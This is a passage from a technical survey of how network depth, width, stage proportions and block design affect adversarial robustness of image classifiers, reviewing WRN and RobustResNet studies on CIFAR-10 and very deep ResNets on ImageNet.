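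The checkpoints of Huang, Wang and colleagues provide a more direct test. WRN-34-R has about 24 million weights in its last stage and WRN-34-12 about 51 million, so WRN-34-R should lose less robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints. It did so in four of the seven comparisons under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R lost 2.56 points and WRN-34-12 lost 3.35 with TRADES, and they lost 2.58 and 3.53 with MART. With ordinary adversarial training, the method behind the original finding, WRN-34-R lost slightly more, 3.28 points against 3.12 on CIFAR-10 and 2.48 against 2.15 on CIFAR-100.

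WRN-34-R's average lead was about 1.0 point at the best checkpoint and 1.3 at the last, so most of it was present before the decline. With 500,000 extra images, both networks lost less than 0.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last, yet WRN-34-R still led by 0.60. A smaller decline late in training therefore explains at most part of the lead. The result with extra images is not decisive, though, because WRN-34-R also uses twice the FLOPs.

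Lin, Yu and colleagues found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that catastrophic overfitting, which can occur with one-step attacks, distorts the early layers sooner and more severely than the later ones. A smaller last stage may therefore offer little protection against it.

### Resolution and computation in the early stages

Capacity may be more useful in the early stages because they work on a finer grid. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of VGG and residual networks with clean or adversarial images. They traced vulnerability to the early layers and found that adversarial retraining of the late layers alone did not make a network robust. This shows that the early layers have to learn from adversarial images, but not that they need more channels or blocks. The late layers also matter. In *Improving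 Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine Tuning*, Zhu (2023) fine-tuned individual layers of an adversarially trained network, and a convolution in the last stage gave the worst trade-off between robustness and generalization.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, tested resolution more directly. They enlarged the grids inside several networks, using either larger input images or convolutions that skip fewer positions, and improved both clean and robust accuracy. They attribute this to the averaging over grid positions that many networks do just before the final classification. If a perturbation causes independent, zero-mean disturbances at each position, they partly cancel out, and going from an 8×8 to a 16×16 grid halves the typical disturbance in the average. However, an attacker can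 try to push every position in the same direction, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strict assumption. Larger grids also need more FLOPs, which may account for some of the improvement.

The 7-7-1 network moves blocks from the last stage to the first two, so it may have beaten WRN-34-10 because the early stages needed more computation. That doesn't explain why the 10-10-4 network also beat WRN-34-10, since their first two stages are identical. Unless that gain is noise, a full-width last stage must itself do some harm under this training recipe.

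### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Huang, Wang and colleagues note that it would lower $\sigma$ in their bound, and suggest that this is why weight decay matters in adversarial training. A smaller last stage may help for a related reason, by restricting the network much as stronger weight decay would. In their experiments without extra images, Huang, Wang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002, less than half the 0.0005 that Ramkumar and colleagues used, so the full-width network may have had too little weight decay.

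Weight decay can have an effect large enough to account for the gain from narrowing the last stage. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjusting its strength during training gave relative improvements in robustness of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 over the best fixed setting, and also produced smaller weights. For a network with 52% robust accuracy, a 10% relative gain would be about five points, more than twice the gain from narrowing.

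Unlike weight decay, removing channels changes which functions the network can represent. Where batch normalization follows a convolution, the smaller weights produced by weight decay mainly increase the relative effect of each training step and don't directly change the output. The two methods could still reduce overfitting by similar amounts, but Huang, Wang and colleagues did not vary weight decay in their stage experiments, so their results can't show whether one can replace the other.

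### An experiment to separate the explanations

WRN-34-10 and the 10-10-4 network are the natural pair to test because they differ only in the width of the last stage. A researcher could train both with several strengths of weight decay in that stage, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with enough generated images to prevent robust overfitting. The comparison would need AutoAttack and several runs per setting, since the true difference may be less than a percentage point.

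If robust overfitting is the cause, the narrow network's lead should disappear when both networks are trained with the generated images. If narrowing acts like stronger weight decay, the lead should disappear once weight decay is tuned for each network, even without the generated images. If the lead remains after both changes, the Lipschitz explanation becomes more plausible. A further test would be to cap the spectral norms in the last stage of the full-width network, which should recover most of the gain without removing any channels if the Lipschitz explanation is right.

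Testing the role of resolution requires comparing networks that add the same amount of compute at different resolutions. Narrowing the last stage saves about 1.9 billion FLOPs, enough for four more blocks in either stage 1 or stage 2. If the finer grid in stage 1 matters, adding the blocks there should raise robust accuracy more than adding them to stage 2.

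## A test of 855 ways to divide depth and width among stages

Shrinking the last stage frees capacity for more blocks or more channels in stage 1 or stage 2, but the 2021 study did not establish which use is best. Huang, Lu and colleagues tested these choices on a much larger scale in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 855 versions of a three-stage wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and used the best ones to work out how to divide blocks and channels among the stages. They then searched for the best balance between total depth and total width at a fixed number of FLOPs.

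### The two grids

The first grid varied only depth. Each stage had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gives 7³ = 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. The second grid varied only width. Each stage had a width factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 8³ = 512 networks.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained every network the same way, using TRADES with a penalty weight of 6 and no weight averaging or added images. Apart from the loss, this recipe is close to that of the 2021 grids, which used ordinary adversarial training.

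The scores come from CW-40, a 40-step gradient attack whose loss compares the network's output for the correct class with its highest output for a wrong class. CW-40 predicts AutoAttack results better than PGD-20 does. Huang, Lu and colleagues ran all three attacks on five wide residual networks, including WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. Accuracy was 1.5 to 1.7 points higher under CW-40 than under AutoAttack, and 3.7 to 4.2 points higher under PGD-20. Because the gap between CW-40 and AutoAttack is nearly constant, the two should rank networks similarly, at least within this family.

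The paper describes the results of every experiment as averages of several runs, but it gives the number of runs only for some tables and not for the grids.

### Total size and robust accuracy

Huang, Lu and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how far size alone explains robustness. Across all pairs of networks, this is the share in which the larger network is more robust minus the share in which it is less robust. The correlation was 0.561 for total depth and 0.220 for total width. Ignoring ties, the deeper network was therefore more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider network in about 61%.

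Huang, Lu and colleagues conclude that neither correlation is substantial and that adding blocks or channels does not automatically improve robustness. The second claim holds, but a correlation of 0.561 is hard to dismiss. Within this range, deeper networks were usually more robust.

The low figure for width is more surprising, because the width grid covers a much larger range of sizes. Its widest network needs about 25 times the FLOPs of its narrowest, while the deepest network in the depth grid needs only about 5.5 times the FLOPs of the shallowest. The training recipe may partly explain the low figure. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a heavier TRADES penalty, so using a weight of 6 for every network may have been too low for the wide ones.

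Robust accuracy varied considerably among networks with equal FLOPs. Huang, Lu and colleagues give no figure for this spread, but their plots cover scores from about 51% to 54.5%, so it was at most about 3.5 points. For comparison, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised accuracy under CW-40 by 1.37 points and took more than seven times the FLOPs. The arrangement of the stages may therefore matter as much as a large increase in size.

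### The proportions of the best networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues next ranked the networks separately at each total depth. The best had most of their blocks split about evenly between the first two stages and few in the last. The worst had many blocks in the last stage and few in the first two. All these networks have the same width factor, so those with equal total depth have nearly equal FLOPs, which makes this a fair comparison of arrangements.

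The ranking at each total width showed a similar pattern. The best networks had a narrow last stage and wide early stages, with stage 2 the widest, while the worst had a wide last stage and a narrow stage 2. Networks with the same total width can differ in FLOPs, which grow with the square of each width factor, but swapping the factors of two stages hardly changes the total FLOPs. Width factors of 10-14-6 need about as much computation as 10-6-14, so extra FLOPs don't explain why networks like the first ranked above networks like the second.

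Huang, Lu and colleagues turned these patterns into a rule by averaging each stage's share of the blocks and width factors in the top-ranked networks across all the totals. The average ratios were close to 2:2:1 for the number of blocks and 2:2.5:1 for the width factors. Under this rule, a network with 20 blocks would have 8, 8 and 4 in its three stages, and one whose width factors add up to 33 would have factors of 12, 15 and 6.

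The table shows how these proportions redistribute parameters and FLOPs, based on the cost of a block in each stage.

| Division among stages | Parameters in stages 1, 2, 3 (%) | FLOPs in stages 1, 2, 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5, 19, 76 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Depth 2:2:1, uniform width | 8, 31, 62 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Width 2:2.5:1, uniform depth | 9, 56, 36 | 36, 56, 9 |
| Both | 11, 68, 22 | 37, 58, 5 |

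A network that uses both sets of proportions has about two-thirds of its parameters and more than half of its FLOPs in the middle stage. The last stage has about a fifth of the parameters, compared with three-quarters in a uniform network. Neither grid tested this combination, since each varied only depth or only width.

The average of several good layouts isn't necessarily a good layout, and the paper does not state how many networks counted as top-ranked. The best network in the 2021 depth grid had a single block in its last stage, but the new grid started at two, so the 2:2:1 rule may understate how far a designer can shorten the last stage.

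The two studies agree, though, that a small last stage is an advantage. In the 2021 width tests, Huang, Wang and colleagues got their best result with width factors of 10-10-4, which is close to 2:2.5:1. A second team found the same advantage with a different loss, a different attack and several times as many networks, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the new grids, the best networks had equal numbers of blocks in stages 1 and 2, and a larger width factor in stage 2 than in stage 1. If a small last stage helped because it left more capacity for stages with higher resolution, the best networks should have favoured stage 1, where resolution is highest. Resolution may still play a part, but these results don't support putting as much capacity as possible in stage 1.

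### Depth against width at fixed FLOPs

With the stage proportions settled, Huang, Lu and colleagues compared depth with width directly. They defined the depth share of a network as

$$\text{depth share} = \frac{B}{B+K}$$

where $B$ is the total number of blocks and $K$ is the sum of the three stages' width factors. They varied this share from 0.3 to just under 0.95 while holding the FLOPs at about 5 billion, and then repeated the test at about 20 billion.

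The next table translates the depth share into layouts, with approximate sizes at 5 billion FLOPs calculated from the compute per block and the proportions 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1.

| Depth share | Total blocks | Layers | Sum of width factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 72 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 102 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 174 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 139 | 282 | 7 |

At both budgets, robust accuracy rose with the depth share, peaked at about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The plots cover about three points of accuracy at 5 billion FLOPs and two at 20 billion, so changing the depth share changed accuracy by no more than that. Huang, Lu and colleagues concluded that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones at equal FLOPs, and that the best ratio of blocks to width factors is 7:3.

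The steep fall beyond 0.7 is partly due to the scale, on which equal steps add unequal numbers of blocks. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 14 blocks, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 51 and leaves the last stage with a width factor below 2. Such extremely deep and thin networks do badly under this recipe, but the test doesn't show that a few blocks too many would do much harm.

The peak's location is also uncertain. Huang, Lu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the results and plotted a 95% confidence interval around it, but gave no interval for the best share. If the curve is fairly flat near its top, a share of 0.6 or 0.75 could be just as good.

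### WRN-A1 to WRN-A4

Huang, Lu and colleagues combined the 7:3 ratio with the stage proportions into a rule called RobustScaling. It gives one layout for each FLOP budget, and they named the four main layouts A1 to A4. WRN-A1, the smallest, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its depth share is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.70. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that total 30, so its share is 12/42 = 0.29. The share of WRN-70-16 is 33/81 = 0.41.

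The parameters and FLOPs of the four new networks follow from their layouts.

| Network | Blocks | Width factors | Depth share | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 10-10-10 | 0.29 | 36.5 | 5.2 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 0.70 | 18.7 | 5.1 |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 0.68 | 38.3 | 10.8 |
| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 0.70 | 75.2 | 20.2 |
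| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 0.69 | 147 | 40.4 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 16-16-16 | 0.41 | 267 | 38.8 |

Under the plain recipe, Huang, Lu and colleagues found WRN-A1 more robust than WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the FLOPs. They don't tabulate WRN-A1's score, but describe it as similar to that of WRN-34-R, the 2021 network with a narrowed last stage. WRN-34-R scored 54.77% under CW-40 and WRN-70-16 scored 54.52%, so WRN-A1's lead was probably only a few tenths of a point. That lead matters less than the fact that WRN-A1 matched a much larger network.

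WRN-A1 and WRN-70-16 have similar depths, at 35 and 33 blocks. They differ mainly in width, which averages 5 in WRN-A1 and 16 in WRN-70-16, and in how they divide depth and width among stages. The comparison therefore suggests that WRN-70-16 was far wider than was useful under this recipe.

The recipe also made WRN-70-16 easy to match. WRN-70-16 scored only 1.14 points higher than WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack, whereas the stronger recipes of 2020 to 2023 gave it leads of 2.2 to 4.5 points. A small network that matches WRN-70-16 under plain TRADES might fall well behind it with longer training and more images.

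Comparing WRN-A1 with WRN-28-10 is a better test of shape, since the two have nearly the same FLOPs. WRN-28-10 scored 53.15% under CW-40, roughly one and a half to two points below WRN-A1, which has half as many parameters.

Further tests help to separate the sources of this gain. Huang, Lu and colleagues rearranged only the blocks of the uniform networks, for example from 4-4-4 to 5-5-2, or only their width, for example from 10-10-10 to 11-13-6. In small networks, they report that the full rule beat rearranging the blocks alone by about two points and rearranging the width alone by about one. At this size, rearranging the blocks alone can therefore have gained little, and rearranging the width alone perhaps a point. The rest of WRN-A1's lead must come from combining the two changes and from the higher depth share. These estimates are approximate because the differences are rounded.

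### What the 7:3 ratio depends on

The ratio of blocks to width factors depends on how a designer counts both. If depth meant convolutional layers instead of blocks, WRN-A1 would have 70 units of depth and a share of 0.82. The width factor is also arbitrary, because it multiplies the base widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels that Zagoruyko and Komodakis chose. If they had started from 32, 64 and 128, WRN-A1's width factors would be half as large and its share would again be 0.82, without any change to the network.

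The number of channels that a width factor represents also depends on the block. In their later networks with a bottleneck block, Huang, Lu and colleagues gave the 3×3 convolutions twice as many channels for the same width factor. In the first stage of the A4 layout, for example, a width factor of 10 means 160 channels with the ordinary block and 320 with the bottleneck block. The 7:3 ratio is therefore a rule for three-stage networks in WRN notation, not a general law about depth and width.

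Whatever units are used for depth and width, keeping the depth share constant means that both grow as the cube root of the budget, because FLOPs are proportional to depth times the square of width. With eight times the FLOPs, a designer should double both. WRN-A4 has 68 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, compared with 35 and 15 for WRN-A1. The evidence for this rule is that the peak was at about the same depth share at 5 and 20 billion FLOPs. However, two budgets are too few to extrapolate from with confidence, and WRN-A4's budget is twice the larger one.

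Huang, Lu and colleagues fixed the stage proportions before varying the depth share, so the share they found best for networks with a small last stage may not be best for uniform networks. WRN-82-5, with 13 blocks per stage, would have a depth share of 0.72 and about 4.5 billion FLOPs. Comparing it with WRN-28-10 and WRN-A1 would show how much of the gain comes from greater depth and how much from the uneven stages.

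Other uniform networks give some indirect support for more depth. In the 2020 grid, WRN-46-15 (share 0.32) beat WRN-28-20 (share 0.17) at equal size. The highest share in that grid was only 0.41, so Gowal and colleagues tested nothing near the supposed optimum. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the best WRN-70-16 result with WRN-82-8, which has a share of 0.62. But they also trained it on a different mix of images, so its success can't confirm the ratio.

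Networks for ImageNet usually have four stages, but Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Principles* that the earlier scaling rules apply only to three-stage networks. They propose a ratio of channels to blocks, averaged over all stages but the last, that works for any number of stages.

### The new block and the RobustResNets

Huang, Lu and colleagues got most of their headline results from networks they call RobustResNets. These networks combine the A1 to A4 layouts with a new block, so the results can't show what the proportions achieve by themselves.

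The new block is a bottleneck with three changes. Normalization and activation come before each convolution instead of after it. The 3×3 convolution works on separate groups of channels, some of which receive the output of others. A small module then strengthens or weakens whole channels, and its own shortcut prevents it from suppressing them entirely.

Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the block in both the WRN-70-16 layout and their own A4 layout, so the effect of the block can be separated from that of the layout at about 39 billion FLOPs.

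| Network | Parameters (millions) | CW-40, CIFAR-10 (%) | CW-40, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 layout, ordinary block | 267 | 54.52 | 27.24 |
| WRN-70-16 layout, new block | 270 | 57.78 | 29.91 |
| A4 layout, new block (RobustResNet-A4) | 147 | 57.90 | 30.04 |

The new block raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.26 points with the number of blocks and the width factors unchanged. Switching to the A4 layout added another 0.12 points, which is about the variation between runs, and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.22 points. On CIFAR-100, the block added 2.67 points under CW-40 and the layout added 0.13. At this size, the A4 layout used 45% fewer parameters but did little or nothing for robustness beyond what the new block had gained.

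The gains from the block and the proportions also overlap in the supplement's overall figures. Relative to ordinary wide residual networks under AutoAttack, the block alone gained about 3 points, the proportions alone about 2.5, and the two together a little over 3.5. The main paper puts the gain from the proportions at about 2 points. With either figure, a designer who adopts both changes should expect less than the sum of the two gains.

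RobustResNet-A1 to A4 beat uniform networks of similar FLOPs by 2.8 to 3.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and by 1.5 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. Huang, Lu and colleagues averaged these results over three runs, so chance can't explain them. But given the results at 39 billion FLOPs, the block probably accounts for most of the gain in the larger networks.

### Other data sets, losses and recipes

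Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the RobustResNets on several data sets and against several attacks, as they emphasize, but their evidence for the proportions alone is much narrower. Both grids and the depth-share test used CIFAR-10, the plain recipe and mainly CW-40. They used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in experiments on details of the block, such as activation, filter size and normalization, but not in those on depth and width.

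The size of the RobustResNets' lead depended heavily on the training loss. Under CW-40, they led uniform networks by 4.7 to 7.3 points with ordinary adversarial training, but by only 1.5 to 3.2 with MART. The 7.3-point lead reflects an unusually low score for WRN-70-16, which scored 2.4 points below the smaller WRN-46-14. The two MART scores for RobustResNet-A1, 59.34% and 54.42%, are also doubtful. They are identical to its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which suggests a copying error.

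*NERO-Net* (2026) objects more broadly that studies of adversarially trained networks make it hard to assess how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. A designer who intends to use adversarial training anyway only needs to know the combined effect of architecture and training, but this effect may change with the training recipe, as it did here.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained some of the RobustResNets with a stronger recipe of 400 epochs, weight averaging and CutMix. Without added images, RobustResNet-A1 reached 59.39% under AutoAttack, nearly two points above the WRN-28-10 of Rebuffi and colleagues, compared with a lead of 2.76 points under the plain recipe. RobustResNet-A4 reached 61.10%, against 60.07% for WRN-70-16, so its lead shrank from 3.49 points to 1.03. Another team trained the uniform networks, and small differences in training could account for some of the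 change. Still, better training seems to have removed much of the architecture's advantage, especially at the larger size.

The only result for these proportions with ordinary blocks under a stronger training recipe is on RobustBench. WRN-A4, trained with extra images, scores 65.79% under AutoAttack. The WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with 500,000 web images scores 65.88%, a difference of nine test images. For RobustResNet-A1, Huang, Lu and colleagues used an older selection of web images, with which Gowal and colleagues had scored 0.81 points lower. If WRN-A4 used that selection too, it was about 0.7 points ahead of the WRN-70-16 trained on the same images. Either way, the gain from the proportions is well below the roughly two points they brought under plain TRADES. WRN-A4 has 45% fewer parameters than WRN-70-16 but needs about 4% more FLOPs, so the saving is mainly in memory.

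## Very deep residual networks on ImageNet

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that, with FLOPs held fixed on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell once networks became very deep and thin. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained deeper networks on ImageNet without narrowing them, so each deeper network was also larger. Their deepest network, ResNet-638, was still more robust than the next deepest.

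### From ResNet-152 to ResNet-638

Xie and Yuille started from ResNet-152, which has 50 bottleneck blocks, compared with 16 in ResNet-50, and added blocks to make networks of 200, 338, 518 and 638 layers. They trained all five networks for 110 epochs on adversarial images alone, in batches of 4,096.

For each image, the targeted attack picked one of the 1,000 classes at random and pushed the network towards it. This attack is easier to resist than an untargeted one, which pushes towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, because a random class often looks nothing like the image. But the perturbation limit was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The attack took 30 steps of 1/255 in training, and 2,000 steps of the same size from a random starting point in testing.

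The FLOPs in the table follow from the number of blocks, since a bottleneck block costs about the same in every stage.

| Network | Blocks | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | 2,000-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 11.3 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 14.8 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-338 | 112 | 24.8 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518 | 172 | 37.9 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.2 |
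| ResNet-638 | 212 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 46.7 |

ResNet-638 scored 4.5 points higher than ResNet-152 with about four times the FLOPs, a gain of roughly 2.2 points per doubling of FLOPs. The 4.5-point gain barely changed with attack length, staying between 4.5 and 4.8 points from 10 to 2,000 steps. The last 1,500 steps lowered each network's accuracy by at most half a point.

Xie and Yuille give one score per network and no measure of the variation between runs. In their tests of batch size, ResNet-152 scored between 41.9% and 43.3% as the batch size varied from 512 to 8,192, and the default of 4,096 was not the best choice. Since a minor setting can change the score this much, a one-point difference between neighbouring rows is weak evidence, but the steady rise over five networks is hard to explain by chance.

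Most of the gain came from better classification in general. Clean accuracy rose by 5.1 points, while the share of correct predictions that survived the attack rose only from about 68% to 69.5%. Had that share stayed the same, ResNet-638 would still have gained about 3.5 of its 4.5 points. The matched pair in the 2020 CIFAR-10 grid was different, because there the deeper network was more robust at almost the same clean accuracy. (The text of the ImageNet paper puts ResNet-638's clean accuracy at 68.7%, but the full table of results has 67.2%.)

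The paper doesn't state which of the four stages received the 162 extra blocks, so the experiment can't show where in the network the extra depth was useful. The placement also affects the parameter count, since the blocks would add about 45 million parameters if they were all in the second stage and about 180 million if they were all in the third.

### Batch normalization and the starting point

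Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of each channel in the current batch of images during training, and stored averages during testing. In ordinary training the two sets of values end up nearly the same. In an adversarially trained ResNet-152, Xie and Yuille found that the variances of some channels still differed at the end of training. When they used the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%.

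All five networks in the depth series had this correction, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them. But the correction added 3.0 points, more than the 2.4 points gained by going from 152 to 338 layers. Comparing the corrected ResNet-638 with an uncorrected ResNet-152 would show a gain of 7.5 points and overstate the effect of depth. Xie and Yuille did not report results for the deeper networks without the correction, so it is unclear whether the mismatch gets worse with depth.

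They also found that batch normalization works badly when batches mix clean and adversarial images, which have different statistics. ResNet-152 scored only 20.9% when they trained it on both. They took its difficulty representing both kinds of image as a hint that the network was too small, so they tried deeper ones.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Xie and Yuille trained the same architectures on clean images for comparison. Clean accuracy did not improve noticeably beyond ResNet-200. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 0.5 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training, but 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training.

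Those two figures have different starting points, since the ordinary ResNet-152 already classified 78.9% of images correctly and had less room to improve. Depth removed about 2.4% of the remaining errors under ordinary training and 4.2% under adversarial training, which is a smaller contrast. Comparing both sets of networks on clean images is fairer, and on that comparison the adversarially trained networks did benefit much more from the extra layers. The same increase in depth raised their clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

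Xie and Yuille concluded that networks such as ResNet-152 "are still shallow for the task of adversarial learning". They did not name a depth that would be enough, and robustness was still improving at 638 layers. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a smooth curve to their networks' errors under 20-step PGD, as a function of FLOPs, and reported that it extrapolates accurately. This is consistent with gradual improvement and no sudden limit, though five networks are a weak test of any formula.

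They attribute this to the shallower networks underfitting the adversarial training images. They base this on test accuracy, but checking it directly would require robust accuracy on the training images. Rice and colleagues found severe robust overfitting on ImageNet at 4/255, so adversarially trained networks do not always underfit this data set. Underfitting may be more common at the much larger limit of 16/255.

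### The missing wide network

Xie and Yuille describe added depth as a simple way to make a network larger, and they cite Mądry and colleagues as evidence that width helps too. Their experiment shows that depth helps, but because they did not train a wider network, it does not show whether adding the same capacity as width would have helped more.

A ResNet-152 with every channel count doubled would have been a suitable control, because it has about 45 billion FLOPs, almost the same as ResNet-638. *RobArch* later compared depth and width on ImageNet within a fixed parameter budget.

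### Depth, width and resolution in smooth adversarial training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) increased ResNet-50's depth, width and image resolution, mostly using SiLU in place of ReLU. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of SiLU, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, changes smoothly. Xie, Tan and colleagues argue that the jump makes both the training attack and the weight updates worse.

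They trained with a one-step attack at 4/255 for 100 epochs and tested with 200 steps of untargeted PGD at the same limit. These scores are not comparable with those of ResNet-638. When they raised the test limit to 16/255, the attack completely defeated their ResNet-50, which they had trained only for 4/255.

The FLOPs in the next table are approximate multiples of ResNet-50's, calculated from the layouts.

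| Network | Change | FLOPs | Clean accuracy, SiLU (%) | Robust accuracy, SiLU (%) | Robust accuracy, ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 1 | 69.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Depth | 1.9 | 72.9 | 45.5 | |
| ResNet-152 | Depth | 2.8 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x4d | Width | 1.0 | 71.2 | 42.5 | |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d | Width | 2.1 | 73.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50, 299-pixel images | Resolution | 1.8 | 70.9 | 43.8 | |
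| ResNet-50, 380-pixel images | Resolution | 2.9 | 71.6 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d, 380-pixel images | All three | 17 | 78.2 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

With SiLU, the paper's "3x deeper" ResNet-152 gained 3.7 points and its "4x wider" ResNeXt-50-32x8d gained 2.8. These labels make depth look better than width, but the deeper network also uses more computation. ResNeXt divides the channels of each 3×3 convolution into 32 groups, so extra channels add little computation. The "2x wider" ResNeXt-50-32x4d is barely larger than ResNet-50, so its gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence about the value of added capacity.

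ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-50-32x8d make a better pair, since their parameters and FLOPs are within about 10% of each other. The deeper network was 0.4 points more robust, and the wider one was 0.7 points more accurate on clean images. These results are close to a tie, given that each network has only a single score on each measure. Only ResNeXt uses grouped convolutions, so even a clear winner would not have shown whether depth or width alone was the better choice.

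Larger images were less effective. Increasing the image size to 380 pixels took nearly three times the FLOPs of ResNet-50 and gained 1.8 points, about half as much as ResNet-152 gained. Any gain surprised Xie, Tan and colleagues, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

Xie, Tan and colleagues recommend enlarging all three dimensions together. With SiLU, the combined network gained 8.9 points, slightly more than the 8.3-point sum of the gains from the three separate changes. With ReLU, it gained 13.3 points, slightly less than the sum of 14.0. The gains therefore seem roughly additive, while the increases in computation multiply. They report no network that used similar computation but grew only in depth, so their results don't show that combined scaling is the best use of that much computation.

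Changing the activation function raised robust accuracy more than any single increase in network size. Switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to SiLU raised it by 9.3 points with almost no extra computation, while going from 50 to 152 layers with ReLU raised it by 6.4. With SiLU, the same increase in depth added only 3.7 points, and the step from 101 to 152 layers added only 0.5. The gains slowed much earlier than in the ResNet-638 series. The two experiments differ in their attacks, limits and activation functions, so the cause is uncertain, but some of the benefit of depth in ReLU networks may come from making up for a weak training recipe.

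SiLU does not always outperform ReLU. On CIFAR-10, Xie, Tan and colleagues found that SiLU made a ResNet-18 less robust than ReLU did. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that, on small images, ReLU was better in most cases under plain adversarial training, while SiLU was better under a more advanced recipe.

### Cost and stability

Xie and Yuille don't report how long ResNet-638 took to train. They used the training pipeline from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which gives times for the shallower networks. On 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, ResNet-101 took about 38 hours and ResNet-152 about 52. If time grows in proportion to FLOPs, ResNet-638 would need about nine days on the same hardware, or some 27,000 processor-hours for a single run. This largely explains why Xie and Yuille report one score per network and include no wide network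 as a control.

Most of this computation comes from the 30 attack steps. Training with five steps instead of 30 reduced ResNet-152's robustness from 42.2% to 37.8%, a loss almost as large as the gain from increasing depth from 152 to 638 layers. Training ResNet-638 with five steps would take slightly fewer FLOPs than training ResNet-152 with 30. Xie and Yuille did not try this, so their results don't show whether a fixed amount of training compute is better used for depth or for a stronger attack.

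One-step training reduces the computation much further. Xie, Tan and colleagues put it at about 1.5 times that of ordinary training, and *Fast is better than free* reports an ImageNet classifier with 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 after 12 hours. One-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, which Xie, Tan and colleagues used early stopping to avoid when they trained EfficientNets, a family of networks designed by automatic search, for 200 epochs. They report no such failure for the 152-layer ResNeXt, but it is far shallower than a 638-layer network.

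Xie and Yuille mention no failed or diverging runs, even at 638 layers. The only related problem they describe is the mismatch in batch normalization, which they observed in ResNet-152. Their results suggest that residual networks this deep can be trained with a 30-step attack, but they report only one run per network, which isn't enough to show how reliably.

### Work since 2020

Later adversarial training experiments on residual networks much deeper than 152 layers are hard to find. Wang, Li, Xie and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) that the field still centred on small models such as ResNet-50. The robust ImageNet networks in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) include ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two widened versions of ResNet-50, but no deeper ResNet. The main residual network in *Adversarial robustness does not entail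 human-aligned categorization* (2026) is a ResNet-101.

Researchers seeking higher robust accuracy on ImageNet have mostly changed the type of network instead. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models and found that adversarial training worked much better on Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image, than on convolutional networks. The best architecture, the Swin Transformer, exceeded 60% robust accuracy at 4/255.

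This doesn't show that deeper residual networks had stopped improving. According to the 2026 study, the ResNet-101 from the same project had a shorter training schedule than the Swin Transformer, which trained for 300 epochs with stronger data augmentation. Training a ResNet-638 at 4/255 with the Swin Transformer's schedule and augmentation would be a fairer test of what depth can still add, but it would take several times as much compute as the ResNet-101.

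## Depth against width at a fixed parameter budget on ImageNet

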